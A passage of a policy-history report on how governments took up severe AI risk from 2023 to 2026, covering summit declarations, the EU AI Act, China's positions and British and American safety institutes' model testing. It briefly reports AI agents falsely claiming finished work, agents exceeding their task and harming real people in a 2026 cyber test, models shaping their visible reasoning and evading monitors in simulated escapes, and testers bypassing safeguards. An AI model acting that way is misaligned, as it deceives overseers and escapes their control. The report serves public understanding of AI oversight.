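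Britain's welcome to China had limits. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the opening session that China was willing to talk to all sides and help build a global framework, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of "like-minded" governments, which agreed with AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. Britain did not list China among the participants. Wu's ministry said the next day that he had been in the room, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*, but it would not explain why China had stayed out of the testing agreement. *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*, in the state-run newspaper Global Times, accused Western countries of a "hypocritical approach".

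### From the October draft to the Declaration

Britain circulated a draft of the Declaration dated 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted several passages from it, so readers can see what changed in the final two weeks.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
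| Source of harm | models' "most dangerous capabilities" | models' "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Developers with a special responsibility | those with "potentially dangerous" capabilities | those with "potentially harmful" systems |

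Sunak wanted the word "catastrophic" in the declaration and got it, but governments removed the clause that explained most clearly how a catastrophe might happen. The draft described an AI system seeking influence at people's expense, which a minister with no technical background could picture and dispute. The final wording is accurate but relies on "alignment", a term few politicians in 2023 could have defined.

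It is unclear who wanted the clause removed. The European Commission probably did not, since Milligan and Deutsch report that it wanted the text to cover advanced systems escaping control. Some governments may have found the clause too speculative, or drafters may have disliked language that attributed intentions to software.

The list that the UK government published with the Declaration consists of 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the number of countries to 29.

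These governments agreed that capabilities were "not fully understood" and therefore hard to predict, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They gave no probability or date for a catastrophe and did not mention extinction or military AI. They set no limit on what companies could build and recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

Another omission was conflict between states. CSIS observed that the summit's discussion of cyberattacks seemed limited to criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups, whereas officials in Washington worried a lot about Chinese espionage. The hosts could hardly have raised that with China attending. The Declaration is therefore a poor guide to which threats most worried officials, at least in the United States.

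Even the British ministers who had pushed for the text had other priorities. Michelle Donelan told technology executives at Google DeepMind on the eve of the summit that the biggest risk was missing AI's opportunities (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*). She may have said this to please her hosts, but it is consistent with the white paper she had published in March.

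### What participants discussed on the first day

The discussions at the summit went further than the Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each of the eight roundtables. Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the one on loss of control. Participants thought that current systems were fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompting and generally failed when asked to plan. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would escape human oversight. But they also thought that restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable while safety research caught up. The signatories of an open letter had asked for a pause seven months earlier.

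Participants at the table on misuse, chaired by a Canadian minister, concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made it "slightly easier" for unskilled people to carry out attacks, including designing biological or chemical weapons. The interim scientific report of May 2024 was more cautious about biological weapons. Participants at the scientists' table, chaired by Britain's chief scientific adviser, wanted new kinds of model with "non-removable off switches".

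These summaries are weak evidence of what governments believed. Company staff, academics and campaigners joined ministers in the discussions, and the summaries do not attribute points to individual speakers. The statement that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI closely follows the British government's paper of the week before, so the hosts may have written part of the conclusion before the discussion began.

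### The charge that the summit neglected present harms

More than 100 organisations, including trade unions, Amnesty International and Mozilla, wrote to Sunak two days before the summit to call it a missed opportunity. Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group (Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, 2023). The signatories objected that the event was closed, focused on remote dangers and shaped by the companies that built the systems. They wrote that millions of people already faced harms such as "being fired from your job by algorithm" or an unfair loan decision (Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*).

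Kamala Harris made a similar point in London on the first day of the summit. When an elderly man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, is that not "existential for him"? Inside the summit, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation".

The Bletchley organisers had already written that their focus was "not to minimise" misinformation, bias or job losses, which they thought existing international bodies and each country's own policies could handle better. They also held events beforehand on a wider range of subjects. The defence think tank RUSI made much the same argument in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, which described Bletchley as complementing wider work at the UN, the OECD and elsewhere.

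It was reasonable to divide the subjects between international meetings, and two days would not have been enough to cover everything. The organisers' argument was less convincing about Britain, because they pointed to the March white paper as the government's response to everyday harms, and ministers had placed no new duties on developers in that paper.

The criticism also fits the plans for the summit better than its outcome. The Declaration calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" before it turns to frontier AI, so both camps could cite it. Kak herself thought the scope had widened late in the process, and she welcomed the change.

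### The G7 and the Security Council

The G7 had been slower to take up severe risks. When its leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023, they suggested discussing copyright, transparency and disinformation, according to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). The OECD then sent the members a questionnaire, the closest thing to a poll of governments from that year, which it described in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Members ranked disinformation first among the risks, followed by copyright and privacy, as Canada's privacy commissioner told a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). Bias was also near the top.

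By 30 October the list of risks had changed. The G7's voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks companies to test whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or have offensive cyber abilities. It also asks them to test for the risk of models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. It still lists disinformation and bias, but further down.

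The code's list closely tracks the commitments that American companies had made at the White House in July, including the item on self-copying, so it doesn't by itself show that the seven governments had learned a great deal in five months. Some officials in Tokyo or Rome may have understood why a self-copying model would be dangerous, but others could have accepted a list that Washington had already cleared with the industry.

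The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by Cleverly. Secretary-General António Guterres told members that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks, and he supported a new UN body to govern the technology. Jack Clark of Anthropic also spoke, as did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Russia's representative doubted that the council should be discussing AI. Members adopted no text, so the meeting shows only that they paid attention to the subject and heard these warnings.

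In March 2024, all 193 UN members agreed on a General Assembly resolution on AI, led by the United States, that concentrated on development, human rights and access to the technology. The resolution had to be acceptable to every member, including many that have no frontier AI companies and worry more about being left behind than about frontier risk.

### Ulnicane's "governance fix"

Ulnicane (2024) gives the most developed critique of these early efforts in *Governance fix*, a study of the Hiroshima process, the OECD's reports and the Bletchley summit. She found several overlapping centres of decision-making, dominated by a few developed countries. They mostly framed AI as a set of risks to manage and paid little attention to what it was for. In a shorter account, *Governance fix for generative AI?*, she adds that they cast the public debate as a choice between existential and immediate risks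 and expected society to adapt to the technology.

She calls this a "governance fix", after the "technological fix", in which engineers offer a quick technical answer to a social problem. In her view, governments were treating AI policy as a job that experts could finish quickly without asking the public what goals the technology should serve.

Her analysis helps to explain why the declarations leave out the question of whether companies should build more powerful models. Participants at one Bletchley table mentioned a pause, but no government proposed one in the Declaration. A government that asks only how to manage the risks of such models has already assumed that companies will build them. Rachel Leach found the same assumption in the Senate hearings.

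The critique is less persuasive on loss of control. Only expert testing can show whether a given model would copy itself, although public consultation can help settle whether a society wants superhuman AI. The critique's point about rich countries also applies better to the G7 than to Bletchley, which Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended, although Britain wrote the draft.

### How the EU came to regulate "systemic risk"

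Of these groups, only the EU turned its concern into binding law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended on how people used a system. The rules would be strict for a program that screened job applicants and minimal for a spam filter. As in Britain, general-purpose models did not fit rules based on use, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models.

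Commission president Ursula von der Leyen went further in her annual address to the Parliament on 13 September. She read out the one-sentence statement on extinction, six weeks before Sunak did the same, and proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. She quoted scientists and company heads and offered no argument of her own, but this was her most prominent speech of the year.

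France, Germany and Italy endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, accepting that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Within three weeks, they jointly argued against binding rules for foundation models and in favour of codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising start-up, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that binding rules might burden. EU negotiators had reportedly agreed on general guidance for the models in late October, but new disputes then threatened the whole AI Act, according to Taylor Wessing (2023).

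The compromise of December 2023 has two tiers. Developers of any general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this second tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

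GPT-4's training compute was roughly twice the European threshold, so the EU's rule, unlike Biden's, covered a model already in public use. The rule had little effect on European developers at first, since hardly any had trained a model that large.

In the Act, "systemic risk" covers large-scale harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it can include discrimination as well as weapons. The preamble gives examples that reuse language from voluntary texts issued only months earlier. The phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" comes from the Bletchley Declaration, while self-copying models and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city" come from the G7 code. The preamble guides interpretation of the Act but creates no duties.

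The borrowing also means these documents should not count as separate discoveries of the same danger. The G7 took the item on self-copying from the White House commitments, and the EU then took it from the G7. Its presence in all three texts shows that officials in each place accepted it, but reveals much less about how many of them could have explained it.

### China's scholars and China's government

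Chinese scientists do not speak for the Chinese state, though outsiders often treat their statements as official. Yi Zeng spoke to the Security Council as an invited expert. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Bengio, Russell and others in Beijing to propose "red lines" for AI, one of which was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Chinese scholars' views were close to those of their Western co-signatories, perhaps partly because they worked together. Organisers of such meetings also invite people who are already concerned.

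The Chinese government's statements were more guarded. Its rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, dealt mostly with content, which had to reflect "core socialist values". Two weeks before Bletchley, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' technology, a complaint about American restrictions on selling chips to China. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the Chinese delegation at Bletchley asked for more representation of developing countries.

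China's official language became more specific in 2024. In July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, but the phrase is hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the party also uses it for political stability. In September a national standards committee published a much clearer framework, which warns that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. This is more explicit than anything China had agreed to at Bletchley, and close to the clause that was dropped from the British draft. However, the framework is the work of a technical committee and does not show that senior leaders shared the worry.

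A government's refusal to sign a declaration can also give a misleading impression of its position. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that in September 2024 China declined to join 60 countries in a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi and Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. China evidently objected in September to something other than that principle, perhaps the rest of the text or the group promoting it.

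### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced separate texts for leaders and ministers. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which made innovation and inclusivity shared goals alongside safety. China did not adopt it, and had not backed the testing agreement that the same ten countries had joined on Bletchley's second day. Commentators nonetheless saw China's absence from the declaration as a retreat from Bletchley.

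Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement the next day, again without China. It contains the clearest account of severe risk in any of the joint texts. Ministers wrote that AI might meaningfully help non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also warned of models able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or by copying themselves without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. The statement restored, in more technical words, the mechanism that governments had cut from the Bletchley text six months earlier. China's absence may have made agreement easier, or officials may have grown used to the idea.

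Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, made their own commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits. This went beyond the White House commitments, which did not require a company to stop if it found a danger. But each company set its own limits and decided whether it had crossed them, and not all 16 had published a framework by the deadline.

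### Paris and later meetings

France renamed the third summit the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's main statement dealt with access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainability. It included one sentence praising the earlier summits for their work on safety, but did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

| Text | Who agreed | Severe misuse | Loss of control |
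|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, October 2023 | 7 countries and the EU | Weapons, cyberattacks | Models that copy themselves or train others |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cybersecurity, biotechnology | "Issues of control" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons | Evading oversight, deception, self-copying |
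| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

China signed the Paris summit statement in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the statement did not adequately address national security or give enough practical detail on global governance. Britain also had reason to stay close to the new American administration. The signatures are therefore a poor measure of how concerned China and Britain were about AI risk.

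Frontier risks also got less attention at other meetings. Leaders at the G7 summit in Canada in June 2025 barely discussed them, according to *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025). India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. That month, neither the United States nor China signed a declaration on military AI at a meeting of 85 countries in Spain (*US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*, Capacity, 2026).

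The arrangements set up in 2023 have lasted better than the wording of the joint declarations. The Hiroshima process led to a framework, launched in February 2025, under which companies report on their own practices, according to the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August, and its code of practice for the largest models lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess. By February 2026, more than 30 countries and international bodies backed the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, as one of its lead writers said in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the UN planned its own scientific panel to build on this work. The General Assembly established the panel in August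 2025.

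## What governments learned by testing models themselves

Until 2023, governments knew what frontier models could do mainly from the companies that built them. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told senators that AI tools could already supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, but the senators had no way to repeat his company's test. Companies ran most tests of the leading models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

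A government that runs its own tests can check companies' claims about their models and compare rival models on the same tasks. Britain was the first to build a team that did this, although ministers had originally set it up for another purpose.

### From buying AI to testing it

On 24 April 2023 Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they wanted "sovereign" British capability in foundation models and planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services. They also promised work on safety, largely so that businesses and the public would trust the technology enough to adopt it.

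By 18 June the emphasis had shifted towards safety research. Ministers appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as a key focus for the months before the Bletchley summit. In September ministers renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. A minister told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier.

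In November Sunak made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute, or AISI. The science department kept the work that had been the main aim in April, which was finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capability. The institute would test models for misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control. It was not a regulator, would not declare any model safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions.

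### Staff and money

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate to join in April, a month after ministers published their white paper on AI.

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers with 168 years of experience between them, an average of about seven (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). He wanted 50 to 60 researchers by the end of that year and had more than 30 by May.

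Recruitment was the team's hardest problem. In its October report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) admitted that it could not match what companies paid. It still hired Jade Leung from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, joined in early 2024. The government was therefore relying partly on former company staff to test the companies' models. These hires might share their old employers' assumptions, but few other people knew how to do the work.

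Scientists on both sides of the dispute over AI risk also supported the institute. Yoshua Bengio sat on its advisory board with the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Yann LeCun, who thought fears of extinction were misplaced, hoped the institute would bring "hard data" to a field "rife with wild speculations".

The US Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute at the same time, with about a tenth of the British budget, according to TIME. A tenth of £100 million would be about $13 million, but the comparison is rough because the £100 million was start-up funding, not an annual budget. British ministers promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until 2030, provided the need remained. The American institute's offices in Maryland and Colorado were mouldy, but most of the leading companies were under American jurisdiction.

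### What the companies let officials see

In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, his staff were still trying to work out what that meant. They asked for the model weights, which would have let them inspect the models much more deeply than they could by typing in questions. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand the same. Britain dropped the request, and officials privately conceded that making it had been a mistake.

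The two sides agreed that government testers would connect to models running on the companies' computers. Some researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them. The companies therefore promised not to keep logs of the tests or require testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. Irving explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model able to give detailed advice on one could do the same for a dangerous one.

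Under this arrangement, the government gave up part of its main advantage. Ministers had argued that only governments could test for threats to national security because the tests required very sensitive knowledge. Officials could still use that knowledge to choose good substitutes, but they could not check directly whether a model contained a particular secret.

It is unclear how often the companies kept their promise. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited recent reporting that three of the four major developers had not given AISI early access to their latest models. The same month, AISI's *Fourth progress report* described "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing before release. Both accounts could be true if companies shared some models and held back others. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, and TIME could identify three that AISI had tested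 before launch. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, in which the testers found no significant new risks, according to two people with knowledge of the matter.

The American institute reached its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These were voluntary too.

### The British results of May 2024

AISI (2024) published its first technical results on 20 May, just before the Seoul summit. It had tested five language models already in public use. It named the models after colours and would not say which companies had made them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

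For chemistry and biology, experts wrote more than 600 questions and kept them private so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Specialists answered some of the same questions, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most of the models did about as well as the specialists, but the comparison was limited because only two people answered the basic biology questions and only three answered those on advanced chemistry. A separate program graded the models' answers. It almost never marked a wrong answer as right, but its grades often differed from those of human graders on which answers were partly right.

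A model that answers such questions well may not be much help in making a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The institute recognised this and had begun randomised trials comparing how well people perform a task with and without a model's help.

In cybersecurity, testers gave the models puzzles that required finding a hidden piece of text. The best models solved more than half of the 83 puzzles written for high-school students, but made little progress on the 12 written for university students. They did about as well on ten new puzzles that the institute had kept private, so they were probably not just repeating solutions from their training data.

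The institute also tested how well models could work alone on a computer. The two best models completed between 20% and 40% of tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour. None fully completed a task that would take an expert more than four hours. The models often planned well at first but then failed to check their work or correct early mistakes. They also sometimes wrongly reported that they had finished part of a task.

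Most models usually refused direct requests for harmful information, although one complied with up to 28% of the requests in one set. When testers used basic methods to try to bypass the models' safeguards, every model they tried this on complied with almost every request at least once in five attempts.

Outside researchers had already published findings that safeguards were weak. The comparison with specialists on unpublished questions was new, and so was a government running the same security tests on rival companies' models. Models' failures on longer tasks also gave officials their own evidence on loss of control. A model that cannot finish a day's programming is unlikely to evade its operators for long, so these failures supported the common expert view that existing systems were not yet capable enough to escape control.

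### The joint tests of late 2024

The British and American institutes then tested two models together before release. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. They gave their findings to the developers before release and published summaries two to four weeks after it. The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. (NIST is the American standards agency that housed the US institute.)

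| Test | Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

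The test of improving other AI models is relevant to whether AI could speed up its own development. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant the largest improvement humans had achieved.

Neither model was dramatically more capable than those already on sale. The clearest exception was cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that none of the comparison models had solved. Its ten-point lead on the American cybersecurity test came from four challenges out of 40. If the 40 are a random sample of such challenges, o1's score of 45% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

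The scores also depended on how the institutes ran the tests. In December, the institutes compared o1 with the upgraded Claude and the three models that Claude had been compared with in November. The best score among those four models on the British apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% in November to 46% in December, while their best score for improving other AI models fell from 57% to 49%. Either the tasks or the way testers set up the models must have changed, or chance played a large part. An official who read only one of the two summaries could easily have thought its numbers were more exact than they were.

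The American testers found that Claude generally scored well below human experts on multiple-choice biology research questions, but sometimes beat the experts when given specialised software for analysing biological data. Testing a model on its own could therefore underestimate what a well-equipped user could do with it. The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model, so officials probably learned more than the public record shows.

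The American institute brought in specialists from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and two other agencies to test o1, so they could now examine a model before its public release. The two institutes also practised joint testing with Singapore's institute that autumn, using a publicly available model and some tests they knew were probably too easy. NIST explained that the aim was to learn how to work together.

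### The limits of voluntary testing

Both institutes called the joint findings preliminary because they had worked with limited time and resources. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using software tools, and they warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher. The Ada Lovelace Institute had already pointed out in May 2024 that small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version people end up using.

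The Ada Lovelace Institute's main objection was that Britain's AI Safety Institute could not block a model's release or impose conditions on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing is meaningful only with powers like those of a medicines regulator, which can refuse to approve a drug. That goes too far, since developers received the findings in time to act on them and ministers gained evidence they had lacked. But the AI Safety Institute, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell whether its tests had made any model safer.

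Officials also depended on the companies' goodwill, so after the dispute over weights they decided that keeping the companies cooperative mattered more than pressing for deeper access. Irving told TIME that it was hard to avoid such a relationship "in a purely voluntary regime". In March 2025 the institute's director said that companies shared models because they wanted to know about any dangers in them (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). That motive is believable, but it might weaken if the tests began to delay profitable releases. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro that month without first giving the institute access.

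The published tests also measured what models could do when asked, but loss of control depends as well on what they do without being asked. The British institute had planned in its founding paper to study tendencies such as deceiving human operators, but neither the May results nor the joint summaries report any measurements of them. This gap mattered less in 2024 because the models were too weak to do much on their own, but officials could no longer rely on that weakness as the models improved.

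### New names and harder tests

In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names but continued testing for severe misuse. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the centre remained responsible for testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

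Repeated testing let British officials track changes in AI models for themselves. By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 systems. It reported that models now completed 50% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from 9% in late 2023. Its testers still found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined, but finding one that worked for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that other countries copied the institute, and that Australia opened a similar centre in 2026 after Leung had visited its government.

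In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. Testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its testing by 1 October. The incident gave officials first-hand evidence of AI agents doing something their operators had not intended, although they had not designed the test to look for such behaviour.

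On 2 December the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how easily people can catch an AI agent misbehaving. It drew on tests of frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. Developers often monitor an agent by having a second AI model read its actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. In a summary of the research, the institute reported that newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models also more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions in simulated escapes that testers had told them to attempt. The institute knew of no other method that could fully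 replace reading a model's reasoning.

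## Explanations for the change: public use of AI, scientists' warnings, company access, advocacy and rivalry

Six explanations could each partly explain why leaders began to speak of severe risks from AI. They differ in what they predict about when and where officials' views changed, and what officials began to worry about. Governments' own tests cannot explain the change, because they came later. Britain's AI Safety Institute published its first technical results in May 2024, a year after No 10 first mentioned existential threats.

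| Explanation | What should have happened if this was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Officials' and voters' own use of ChatGPT | Concern rises soon after November 2022 wherever people can use it, and centres on harms a user can see |
| Warnings from eminent scientists | Officials change after a warning, and repeat its arguments or name the people who gave it |
| Company heads' access to leaders | Officials change after meetings, and choose remedies that companies like |
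| Advocacy groups and the advisers they fund | Offices with funded advisers change more than offices without them |
| Rivalry with China and national ambition | Governments talk about adversaries and leadership, and avoid rules that would slow their own companies |
| Public opinion | Voters' concern rises first, and officials take up the dangers that worry voters |

### Eight weeks in spring 2023

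National ambition and rivalry with China may have shaped what governments did, but they do not explain why the change came in 2023, because both had stayed much the same for years. British ministers had wanted the country to be an AI superpower since at least 2021, and Schmidt and Work warned Americans about China that same year. Britain's change came in the eight weeks between its white paper of 29 March 2023 and No 10's statement on existential threats on 24 May.

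Eight weeks probably understates how long the change took. Departments spend months agreeing on a white paper, and they may have settled most of this one before OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. Officials had also acknowledged existential risk in a text box in the paper. The change by May was that the Prime Minister's office was willing to mention it.

Several of the proposed causes coincided in those weeks. The letter calling for a pause had come out a week before the white paper. In April the science department took on its only frontier AI researcher. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Then Altman, Hassabis and Amodei came to Downing Street. These events were too close together for their dates alone to show which mattered most.

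Contrary to one popular account, the publication of the one-sentence statement on extinction cannot have prompted No 10's wording, because it came six days after the Downing Street meeting. Sunak might have seen the text early, though, and the statement could have influenced what he did next. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit in June, after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the statement. A commentary on the law blog Inforrm said that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. Both are outsiders' impressions.

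Accounts also differ on who proposed the summit. TIME's sources said Sunak surprised the company heads by inviting them to one. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the company heads argued that Britain could lead an international summit. If they did, the companies influenced Britain's most visible response to AI risk before officials had planned it. Both accounts could be right if each side already had a similar idea.

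### Why earlier warnings changed so little

Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking gave their warnings in 2014, and Bostrom repeated his in Parliament in 2017. The Lords committee heard the case and set it aside, and the 2021 strategy endorsed it on page 60. Warnings from famous people were not enough to change the British government's priorities in the years before ChatGPT.

By 2023, officials could try a system that wrote essays and computer code, so they no longer had to imagine what a capable machine might be like. The people giving the warnings had also changed. Bostrom is a philosopher and Hawking was a physicist, whereas Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had helped invent the methods behind the new models and said they had changed their minds about the danger. Because they were warning about their own life's work, they were harder to dismiss as outsiders or salesmen.

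Researchers' median estimates of extinction risk had not risen, so officials were responding to more prominent warnings and perhaps to evidence of faster progress.

The earlier warnings were still useful. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Lords committee had raised the idea of an international summit in 2018, five years before Sunak held one. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy tends to change when a recognised problem, a ready-made proposal and favourable politics come together. On that view, advocates and researchers had already supplied proposals between 2014 and 2022 when ChatGPT prompted politicians to look for them.

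### One technology, several national reactions

People in most rich countries could use ChatGPT from the same day, but their governments reacted differently, which suggests that public use did not determine what officials feared. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy. Sunak took up existential risk. France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley Declaration and then opposed binding rules for the models it described. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, yet in 2024 a Chinese standards committee described the risk of AI systems seizing control more plainly than most Western governments had. Chinese companies had released their own chatbots by then, so experience of the technology may still have mattered.

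In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. Of the 318 they found, 74 were really about AI. Three academics each sorted a share of these by main argument. The categories included short-term risks, which were concrete problems such as biased facial recognition, and long-term risks, which were hypothetical or existential.

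The readers classed 32 articles as no risk, 31 as short-term risk and 11 as long-term risk. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, and those on short-term risk increased much more than those on long-term risk. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the 11 long-term articles, someone from industry wrote the other, and politicians wrote none.

Politicians wrote none of the 11 articles on long-term risk, which fits the argument of Bruinsma and colleagues that academics led the Swedish debate, but the numbers are small. Politicians wrote only 14 of the 74 articles overall, so there would be about an 8% chance of this result even if the 11 were a random selection from the 74. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, which weakens the evidence further. The table of authors also mistakenly sorts only 12 of the politicians' 14 articles by type of risk, but the missing two cannot be about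 long-term risk because all 11 of those articles are accounted for.

Sweden had ChatGPT and prominent scientists who warned of extinction, and Max Tegmark, who started the pause letter, is Swedish. Yet none of the 15 newspaper articles by computer scientists concerned long-term risk, and 13 were about short-term risks. A politician who followed the national newspapers would have found that Sweden's computing experts had different worries from Hinton and Bengio. Politicians may also have been silent partly because the EU was writing the rules.

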